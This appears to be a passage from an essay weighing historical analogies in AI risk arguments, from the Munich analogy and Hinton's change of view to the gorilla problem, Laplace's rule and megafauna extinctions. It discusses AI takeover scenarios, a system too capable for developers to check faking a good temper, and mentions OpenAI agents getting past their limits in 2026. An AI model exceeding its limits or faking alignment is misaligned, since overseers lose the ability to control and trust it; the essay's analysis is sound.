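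*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested analogies on a much larger scale, in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. In one scenario, set in 2030, China invades Taiwan and the US president decides on a strong military response. Some participants also read that he had justified this by pointing to the Munich Agreement of 1938, which failed to satisfy Hitler. Across all the scenarios, the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher when he used a historical analogy. The effect generally held for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves, which counts against the idea that people accept only the precedents that suit them.

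It is less clear that the history itself persuaded people. In the third experiment, some participants read that government experts had reached the same conclusion about China from their own experience, and this was about as persuasive as the Munich analogy. Perhaps any reasonable-sounding argument would have helped. The analogies also improved people's view of the president's personal qualities by about 14 points, so some participants may have trusted him more because he seemed to know some history. Comparisons with the Vietnam and Philippine-American wars had no significant effect. The president used those to explain why he had not tried to overthrow Iran's government, so they did not directly support the limited strike he had chosen.

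Politicians with positions to defend seem to behave differently. In January 1991 Congress debated whether to authorize war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Supporters brought up Munich, and opponents brought up Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, concluded that these analogies were mostly "post-hoc justifications" for choices that came from ideology and party loyalty.

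Presidents have also been selective about analogies. *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* notes that American leaders avoided mentioning Munich in crises where they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. Dwight Eisenhower did not invoke it when Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. He could have drawn the parallel, since a large power was using force against a weaker country, but it would have supported the case for a war he did not want.

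I would not conclude from this that analogies have no influence on politicians.

A member of Congress who turned against foreign wars in 1968 because of Vietnam would have appeared in 1991 to have an antiwar ideology, and the Vietnam analogy would have seemed to have no further influence. Similarly, someone's settled view of AI could contain comparisons they absorbed years ago and no longer notice.

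Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) makes the best-known case that analogies influence decisions. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to reason, for example about what is at stake and whether a policy will succeed, as well as to justify their choices. His main case is the American decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea in private, where they had no public to persuade. They took Korea as evidence that the United States could stop a communist takeover, but also that China might join the war if American forces went too far. Khong thinks this helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over the harsher options under consideration.

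The two accounts explain different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Members of Congress were voting for or against a war, and their parties had already taken sides. Johnson's advisers had to choose among several ways of fighting a war, and they could not work out which was best from their general opposition to communism. If AI is similar, a precedent will have little effect on whether an expert fears catastrophe, but more effect on what the expert proposes to do about it. The lesson Ord draws from the Manhattan Project is about what to do.

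### How Hinton changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton is a useful case because he changed his mind in public. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. He has talked about aliens and tiger cubs ever since, but that doesn't show that a new analogy changed his mind.

But Hinton was already using one of his main comparisons long before. In a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom published in November 2015, he was asked whether people could control an AI. He said that a baby can control its mother, but that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He made almost the same point ten years later when he proposed "maternal instincts" for AI. In 2015 he carried on with his research. The comparison was just as alarming then, but it didn't seem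 urgent because he expected no such machine before 2070.

He says he changed his forecast because of what he learned about the machines. He had long assumed that neural networks would get better as they became more like brains. Then he noticed that large language models stored far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn different things and share them directly, whereas people have to explain what they know in sentences. He decided that the machines might already have a better way of learning than brains do.

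Hinton's account fits the explanation that people form a picture of AI first, and their opinions and analogies follow from it. It also agrees with the podcast study, in which people disagreed more about forecasts and causes than about facts. The brain is itself an analogy for a neural network, and Hinton changed his mind when it failed him, so an analogy seems to have shaped his opinion in the way Khong describes. But evidence about AI undermined that analogy, rather than a rival story from history. Hinton also gave this account after the event, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

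### Which comes first

The evidence suggests, though not strongly, that experts' opinions and their preferred precedents both come mainly from an underlying picture of AI. The podcast study concerns the logic of arguments, Field's clusters are correlations, and Hinton is one person. Some experts may also choose precedents to defend a conclusion that suits them, as members of Congress seem to have done. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, which could reflect their interests, but people who fear AI may also avoid industry jobs.

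A vivid comparison probably changes the opinions of people who have not thought much about AI somewhat. The experiments on foreign policy show that this can happen. An effect of around seven percentage points would matter in an election or a vote on a law, but it is far too small to explain why some experts put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others above 90%.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether people's opinions about AI shape their choice of analogies or the analogies shape their opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it, is a good model. Participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of material such as news features, and answered again. Before and after reading, they also described a conversation between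 a person and a chatbot in their own words, so the researchers could compare their language.

An experiment could give different groups different material to read. Before and after reading, participants would estimate the probability of catastrophe, say whether AI will have its own goals and stay under control, and name the past case that AI most resembles. They should come up with the past case themselves, because a list would suggest comparisons to them. The three explanations predict different results across the groups.

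| What the group reads | If analogies produce opinions | If opinions choose analogies | If both follow from a picture of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new historical comparison, with no new facts about AI | Risk estimates change | Estimates stay the same | Estimates change only in people whose picture of AI changes |
| Other people's risk estimates, without reasons | Estimates may change, but precedents stay the same | Precedents change along with estimates | Estimates may change, but precedents stay the same |
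| Evidence about how AI systems behave | Estimates change only in people who adopt a new precedent | Precedents change only in people whose estimates change | Estimates and precedents change in people whose picture of AI changes |

A fourth group should read the same argument as the first but without the historical case, since Blair and colleagues found that experts' reasons persuaded people about as well as history did. A fifth should read something irrelevant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4-percentage-point difference between two groups, the study would need about 720 people in each group, or 3,600 in all. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy enough. Recruiting that many AI experts would mean inviting some 36,000 at Field's response rate of about 10%, so it would be more practical to question a smaller panel of experts every few months and see whether their forecasts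 or their favorite precedents change first.

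## When does a comparison with the past count as evidence?

Someone who picks an analogy to defend an opinion may still pick a good one, because its quality depends on the argument rather than the speaker's motives.

In the simplest argument by analogy, the source has features A and B, the target has A, and we conclude that the target probably has B too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might have life. Mars, for instance, resembles Earth in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and having at least one moon. Earth has life, so perhaps Mars does too. Such arguments don't guarantee their conclusions, and philosophers still disagree about what makes one stronger than another.

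### Why counting similarities is not enough

John Stuart Mill thought we could judge an analogy by counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he reasoned, there is a 0.9 probability that they share any further one. Paul Bartha explains two problems with this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). There is no correct way to divide a thing into properties, so anyone can change the score by listing them differently. Many similarities are also irrelevant. "Has the same color as" among swans has the same logical structure as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do.

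A closer resemblance can even make an argument weaker. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like those lakes today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy is stronger evidence for life on ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars was less like the lakes.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse suggested writing the source and the target in two columns. Similarities between the two run horizontally, while relations within each column run vertically, such as whatever connects a planet's having a moon with its having life. Mill counted only horizontal relations. Hesse thought the vertical ones mattered more and required them to be causal, meaning that A must help bring about B in the source and nothing may rule out the same kind of cause in the target. *Analogy*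 (Gentner, 2025) similarly defines an analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things compared are alike. The physical differences between a data center and an ape are therefore no objection to the gorilla problem.

Bartha thinks Hesse was nearly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. This was a good argument even though he knew only that the twelve properties occurred together with this one, and knew of no cause linking them. Bartha therefore requires some clear connection between A and B in the source, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. A single difference between source and target can defeat the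 argument if it breaks that connection.

Courts decide whether a past case applies by looking at the reason for its rule. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the manufacturer could foresee the harm and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to the supplier of a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the judges knew the reason for the rule, so they could tell that the workman's chance to examine the crane was the difference that mattered.

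Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal logic, so deciding whether a comparison counts as evidence requires knowing the facts about both the past case and the present one. This is difficult for AI, because people disagree about the facts of the present case.

A good analogy may also show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might kill pain as morphine does. He was right, but confirming this took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people.

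### Testing the calculator

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (IEEE Spectrum), Stuart Russell lists arguments that he thinks hardly merit refutation. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI.

The calculator analogy infers that AI is harmless because AI, like a calculator, beats people at mental work. But a calculator is harmless because it does only arithmetic, has no goals and waits for someone to press a key, not because it is good at arithmetic. The argument therefore fails whatever AI is like, since beating people at mental work has no connection to harmlessness even in calculators.

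An optimist can repair the comparison with calculators by choosing shared features that better explain why calculators are safe: a narrow job, no goals, and no action without an operator. A spam filter with the same features should be safe for the same reasons. A software agent that works for hours on one instruction is a worse match. It may still turn out to have no goals of its own, as many optimists believe, but the calculator provides no evidence about that, so the argument for the agent's safety rests entirely on a claim about AI.

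The calculator is a better precedent for schools. In a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72% of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, according to Scientific American. Schools coped anyway, presumably because the calculator did only part of the exercise. Teachers could still ask which calculation a problem called for, or keep calculators out of exams.

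Exams can still be held without machines, so part of this carries over to chatbots. But a chatbot can also choose the method and write out the working, which a calculator left to the student. Sam Altman has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro calls that comparison misleading in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* (2025). None of this bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

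Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* draws a more ambitious lesson from machine arithmetic. It asks anyone who fears mass unemployment to consider why digital computers didn't make mathematicians obsolete. A likely answer is that computers took over the calculations and left people to find the proofs. The history hasn't changed, but it is weaker evidence about AI now that AI finds proofs too.

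### Testing the great apes

The same analysis applies to Russell's gorilla problem. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his claim about gorillas that "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The shared feature is living alongside something more intelligent, and the inferred feature is being at its mercy.

Intelligence and control are less closely connected than they seem. Carlsmith (2021) says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans got control by working in large groups, using technology and what earlier generations had learned.

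A pessimist can repair the argument by making the shared feature a large gap in the ability to build up and use knowledge. When one group is far better at this than another, the weaker group's fate tends to depend on what the stronger group does. This plausibly explains what happened to the gorillas.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, denies that it could happen to humans in the same way. He regards the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees as a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. People already have language and a culture that accumulates, so an AI could only have more of what they have. This is a real disanalogy, but it would be decisive only if smaller gaps never led to a loss of control. People have often lost their land to other people who had the same capacity for language and culture but better weapons and organization. An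 AI might also have a very large advantage of degree. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, and that software is much easier to copy than a brain. (Speed is not intelligence, of course, and a fast calculator is still a calculator.)

Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Russell concedes the point about apes when he states the problem, saying that the ancestors of gorillas created the human lineage "accidentally". Because the apes had no control, their case can't show whether people's control will be good enough.

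So the ape argument gets further than the calculator argument. Once repaired, it has a plausible connection in the source, and the relevant difference between the two cases may or may not be large enough to defeat it. That makes the danger worth investigating, but it doesn't give a probability. Carlsmith didn't use the ape argument to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities he assigned to six steps in an argument about incentives, training and deployment. He got about 5% in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

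### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Few people who hear about the gorillas go through these steps. The researcher Matthew Barnett extended this complaint to AI risk analogies in general in a January 2024 essay, *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies*. He argued that listeners constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend this. Listeners come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave and the impression that a credible model supports it, when no such model exists.

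Barnett also objected to how people choose analogies. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might attack its owner once it grew up. Barnett asked why she hadn't compared it to raising a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows a carefully raised creature could turn on people, but he saw no reason to think it a better guide than the retriever to how likely that is.

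Bartha's test also applies to Barnett's retriever. Retrievers are gentle because breeders selected gentle dogs for generations, and developers similarly select AI systems for helpful behavior. Nobody bred chimpanzees this way, so the retriever is the closer comparison in this respect. But breeders could judge the adult dogs they had produced, because no dog was clever enough to fake a good temper. Developers may not be able to judge a system more capable than they are as reliably. Which animal is the better analogy therefore depends on how well people can check what training has produced, and someone who already knew that would not need the analogy.

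Barnett has raised similar questions about chess. Pessimists often point out that anybody can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves, and they expect a superintelligence to win in the same way. Barnett asks why people and AI would be playing a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and why all the humans would be on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asks whether winning means killing everyone or only ending up with more resources. The rules of chess settle these questions and so connect superior skill with the opponent's defeat. The argument about AI needs something else to make that connection.

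In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, which critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They report that the book's main chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no experiments. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* also argues that the book's parables have little value without evidence.

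Their best objection is to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts all the network's parameters directly. If evolution had so little control over human desires because it could influence them only through genes, its failure doesn't show that developers will fail too. This difference matters under Bartha's test because it concerns the mechanism that connects A and B.

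Barnett and colleagues then offer analogies of their own, and think training an AI is more like bringing up a person. Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably come to think so too, so the training works as intended. But children may absorb the morals around them partly because humans evolved to care what other people think of them. A neural network doesn't start with that instinct, so we need another reason to expect the same result. Their observation that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 is better evidence, because it concerns AI directly. Such evidence can also count against them, as it did when OpenAI's agents got past their limits in the summer of 2026.

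They also mention Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. Microsoft shows that something can be hard to control without being all-powerful, but Carlsmith observes that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them. The example also doesn't show how long the middle stage would last for AI, or whether the problems would be visible during it.

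### What an analogy can still do

Barnett's critics have two good replies. One is that an analogy can make a single point without claiming overall likeness. Carlsmith, for instance, says that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain but isn't *trying* to spread, as a power-seeking AI would be. He uses the comparison only for that contrast, so listing other differences between software and nuclear contamination wouldn't weaken his argument.

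Sophia Hatz makes a similar defense in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Several of the 43 works she reviews discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI is that a country will not accept an agreement that locks in its rival's lead. This lesson depends on how rival states behave, so it would hold even if AI had nothing in common with uranium.

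Hatz goes further and argues that some uses of the analogy do not rely on similarities at all. I doubt that this is true of her example of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The two technologies needn't be alike, but the proposal borrows the logic of nuclear deterrence, so it works only if the threat of sabotage would frighten governments into restraint roughly as the threat of nuclear retaliation did.

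The other reply to Barnett is that people without a technical model need something concrete. A legislator who has to vote on an AI law cannot follow a dispute about gradient descent, and will form some picture of AI before researchers work out a better theory. Without a careful comparison, the legislator will probably use a careless one, such as comparing AI to a calculator or a robot from a film.

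This is a good reason to use analogies to explain something, but it doesn't make them better evidence, because people's need for a picture doesn't affect its accuracy. A speaker can reduce the danger by naming the one feature meant to carry over, and by using several different comparisons so that listeners don't fix on one. Barnett's title leaves room for analogies used this way.

### Why a hand-picked example proves little

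Even an apt precedent may be weak evidence because of how the speaker found it. Suppose that 40% of the relevant precedents went badly if AI is dangerous, and 10% if AI is safe. Someone draws one precedent at random, and it went badly. That result is four times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A listener who began with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous should now put it at about 31%.

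Now suppose the speaker searches 50 precedents for a bad one and reports it. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵⁰, or almost exactly 1, if AI is dangerous, and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995, if AI is safe. The speaker was nearly certain to find a bad case either way, so the ratio is about 1.005 and the listener should stay at about 10%.

The evidence fades gradually as the search gets longer:

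| Precedents searched for one bad case | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AI is dangerous, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 11% |
| 50 | 1.005 | 10% |

Optimists have the same problem, and in this example theirs is slightly worse. One good precedent drawn at random has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, which would lower the 10% to about 7%. But most precedents went well under either assumption, so an optimist who looks through 50 of them is even more certain to find a good one, and the ratio is then practically 1.

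Even if the speaker did no searching, other people have already selected which precedents are well known. Cane toads are famous because they were a disaster, and few people could name a species that was introduced to Australia and promptly died out. Selection also happens within each comparison, since, as Bartha points out, an advocate will stress the similarities and a critic the differences.

The numbers are invented, and the example makes several assumptions. The most important is that the past is relevant to AI. The danger of AI can't change what happened to earlier technologies, so the 40% and the 10% make sense only if a common cause, such as how well societies manage new powers, affects both that danger and those earlier outcomes. The example also assumes that everyone agrees which precedents are relevant and which went badly. Disagreements about this are disputes about reference classes.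 Finally, it assumes that the cases are independent, which Hiroshima and Chernobyl, for example, are not really.

It also assumes that the listener knows how the speaker chose the case. If the listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker drew one case at random or searched 50, the ratio is about 1.28, which would raise the 10% to a little over 12%. Finally, it assumes that the listener doesn't already know the historical record. Under the standard theory of probability, people should update their beliefs only on new evidence, so a historian who has already taken the cane toads into account should not become more worried on hearing about them again. A reminder could still help if it drew attention to a connection the historian had missed.

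A speaker who reported all 50 outcomes would provide far more evidence than one who reported only the worst. With these numbers, 12 or more bad cases would favor the view that AI is dangerous, and 11 or fewer would favor the view that it is safe. A hand-picked case can be worth more than the table suggests if it shows that something is possible or reveals a mechanism that people can then look for in AI. If it reveals a mechanism, the number of precedents the speaker searched to find it matters very little, because the evidence will come from examining AI.

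## Does one disaster prove more than many false alarms?

Arguments about AI risk often set one disaster against a list of false alarms. A pessimist brings up Castle Bravo, a nuclear test that had more than twice the yield its designers expected. An optimist replies with novels, radio dramas and comic books, which frightened people but did little harm. One disaster is enough to prove that a disaster is possible. The list of false alarms is an informal base rate, and it gives a probability only if someone counted the cases fairly and AI belongs among them.

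### Rutherford and Szilard

Pessimists often cite a possibility proof from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reason to say so, because according to UnHerd, physicists had to fire so many protons to hit one lithium nucleus that they used far more energy than they got out. The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of a way around this while crossing a London street. If a neutron could split an atom that then released two neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself.

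Stuart Russell tells this story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in reply to the suggestion that superintelligent AI is centuries away. He points out that the idea that refuted the authority's denial came only hours later. He thinks a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility that AI will end the world is enough to justify concern, but he doesn't claim that the story proves it will.

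The story shows that a leading expert with a sound technical reason can be wrong about what is impossible. But experts also said that perpetual motion machines were impossible, and they were right, so the story doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible. Rutherford's view was also disputed at the time. The chemist Frederick Soddy disagreed with him, so a well-informed person in 1933 had grounds for doubt even before Szilard.

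Nuclear physics also produced a famous false alarm, the fear that a chain reaction might blow up the world. *Don't Worry*, an essay on this fear, traces it to the first years of the twentieth century, long before anyone knew how to start a chain reaction. The Los Alamos calculation about igniting the atmosphere addressed a version of it. Someone who believed every warning about atomic energy would have correctly expected the bomb but also wrongly expected the world to end.

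### The argument from coffee

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about the optimists' counterpart to Russell's story. People kept telling him that because some past fear, such as overpopulation or global cooling, had come to nothing, the fear of AI would too. The latest example was coffee, which had once alarmed kings and queens. Alexander compared this reasoning to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

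Alexander then admits that Russell's story, which he had liked, has the same form. An unfriendly listener could summarize it as "one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible". He therefore looks for a reading that would make either argument respectable.

He first tries treating them as existence proofs, meaning proofs that something is possible. Such a proof refutes people who are certain the thing can't happen, but few people claim to be. Someone who doubts they will win the lottery has no reason to become more hopeful after hearing about a past winner.

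Perhaps the coffee example instead reminds listeners of many other moral panics that came to nothing. This would be a fair argument if false alarms were more common than ignored dangers, but Alexander can easily list ignored dangers, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. He suspects that nobody has done the count needed to support the argument, and that such a count may be impossible.

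Alexander also considers whether coffee could be one modest piece of evidence among many. News that Russia has good tanks should count for something in an argument about who will win the war in Ukraine if the speaker came across it by chance, but for almost nothing if the speaker went looking for Russian strengths. A hand-picked precedent is just as weak. He ends the essay still not knowing what people who use the coffee argument are thinking.

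The story could also be a warning about the motives of people who raise alarms, since kings had thrones to protect, but he doesn't test this reading. It would make the story relevant to AI companies that talk up the dangers of their own products, and less relevant to Geoffrey Hinton, who began his public warnings after he left Google.

In a footnote, Alexander adds that coffee may not have been a false alarm. Monarchs feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and he says people did organize in them before both the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Charles II tried to close England's coffeehouses in 1675, and his brother James II lost the throne thirteen years later. Coffee was safe to drink, but the kings were worried about revolution, so a count of false alarms needs to be based on what people actually feared.

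### The printing press and the alien starship

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more careful argument from history, which doesn't depend on the past fear having been silly. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he compares AI with the printing press. He credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also connects it with the writings of Lenin and Hitler and with Europe's wars of religion. He would still choose to have the press "in a heartbeat".

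Cowen mainly argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time really knew what the printing press would do, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that discussing the future at length makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together.

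Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People couldn't predict what it would do, but they wouldn't conclude that it must be harmless. Killing everyone might be only one item on a list of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that wouldn't make its probability 1%. The items aren't equally likely, and adding more of them wouldn't make anyone safer.

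Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, also wants to know what probability Cowen has in mind when he calls extinction a "distant possibility". Such phrases have caused confusion before. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, which Rabi didn't consider remote at all.

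Alexander's label isn't entirely fair to Cowen, who also makes a practical argument. Cowen thinks the long calm Americans have enjoyed is ending no matter what they do about AI. People therefore have to choose between uncertain futures, and in some of them China leads in AI. Uncertainty by itself doesn't favor either stopping or going ahead.

But Cowen's agnosticism weakens his argument from the printing press. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical invention, the good results of the press are no reason to expect good results from AI, unless radical inventions usually turn out well. Cowen gives no base rate to show that they do.

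A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* raises a different objection. Engineers can predict that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. On this view, AI pessimists' prediction is more like the one about the meltdown, so the failure to foresee the Reformation doesn't count against them. But engineers have a tested theory of reactors, and nobody has one for superintelligence. By May 2023, according to EconTalk, Cowen was saying that people who fear extinction needed to make a more convincing case.

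### A hundred inventions and no extinctions

Alexander tries to supply the base rate that Cowen leaves out. Suppose there have been a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed humanity. The next one still could, just as an urn that has yielded a hundred white balls could still contain a black one.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard way to handle such cases, the rule of succession. Assume that every invention has the same unknown probability *p* of killing everyone, and that before looking at history we consider all values of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If *p* is the true value, the probability of *n* harmless inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long harmless record makes high values of *p* implausible. Averaging *p*, with each value weighted by how well it predicts the record, gives the probability that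 the next invention is fatal:

∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

For *n* = 100, this is 1/102, or just under 1%. If *s* of the *n* cases went badly, the rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The answer depends on how one counts inventions and on the starting assumption. Someone who counts only 20 general technologies gets about 4.5%, and someone who counts 1,000 gets 0.1%. With no history at all, the rule gives a probability of one half, so it would have given the first plow an even chance of ending the human race, which few people would accept.

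The rule also implies that there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred inventions will kill everyone. An optimist could reasonably take this as a sign that Laplace's starting assumption is much too pessimistic for this question. However, the record can't rule out a risk that high. If every invention had a 1% chance of killing everyone, we would still see a hundred harmless ones in a row about 37% of the time. If the chance were 5%, we would see that only about 0.6% of the time. A hundred harmless inventions are therefore good evidence against a risk of one in twenty, but they can hardly distinguish one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, which is an important difference for someone deciding whether to build superintelligence.

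### What happened to the large mammals

Alexander then gives a rival base rate. By his count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and the older species disappeared every time. Under Laplace's rule, twelve out of twelve gives a 13/14 chance, or about 93%, that the next case will end the same way. He offers this only to show how easy it is to produce the opposite answer. The count is also rough. Some of these species may have evolved into their successors instead of losing to them, and fossils suggest that *habilis* and *erectus* shared East Africa for about half a million years.

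The effect of modern humans on other mammals is better documented. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of roughly the last 50,000 years. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a metric ton or more survived, including three elephant species and four rhinoceros species. About half of all mammal species over 44 kilograms died out, according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*.

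Small mammals did far better than large ones. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species of all sizes that have gone extinct in the last 126,000 years. About 5,700 are alive today, so about 6% have been lost.

| Reference class | Cases that ended in extinction | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture (extinction of humans) | 0 of 100 | 1% |
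| Mammals of all sizes | 351 of about 6,050 | 6% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a metric ton or more | 46 of 57 | 80% |
| Older human species, by Alexander's count | 12 of 12 | 93% |

Scientists have argued about the causes of the extinctions for over 200 years. Svenning and colleagues find strong evidence that humans were the main cause and little evidence for a climate explanation, though they acknowledge the topic is still controversial. The University of Gothenburg reports that human impact can explain 96% of mammal extinctions over the last hundred thousand years.

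Humans don't clearly belong with either the large mammals or the small ones. An average adult weighs about 62 kilograms, and people breed slowly, a trait that made large animals vulnerable to hunting. But more than eight billion people live across every continent, and in that respect they are more like rats than mammoths. It is also unclear whether size would matter to an AI, which wouldn't hunt people for meat.

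A species can also survive but lose most of its population. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses genetic data to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 living species of large animals, and finds that 91% of them declined. It estimates that the total abundance of large animals fell by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. A similar fall in the human population could well be an existential catastrophe, even though the table would count humanity as a survivor.

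Africa lost about 25% of its large mammals and North America lost 69%, according to *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity*. A common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside early humans and had time to adapt to them. This should encourage optimists who expect AI to arrive gradually, and skeptical forecasters also put weight on slow change, but the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt.

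The precise percentages in the table make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 57 giant plant-eaters all met the same new species, so they aren't 57 independent tests. If the class is "arrivals of a much more capable species", it contains little more than one well-documented case. After a single case that went badly, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds probability that the next will too, which is not far above the one half it gives with no evidence.

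### Why nobody finds their own extinction in the record

The record of harmless inventions has a different weakness. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on disasters such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth, points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Anyone who counts the inventions that have killed everyone will therefore get zero, however dangerous inventions are.

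*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how people underestimate risk because observers exist only where their ancestors survived. In the model, a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and the observers' ancestors survive it with probability *Q*. If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, then out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no catastrophe. The other 500 have one, and observers eventually appear on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, had a catastrophe. If *Q* were zero, no observers would find a catastrophe in their planet's past.

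Survival can still be evidence about risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At a risk of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

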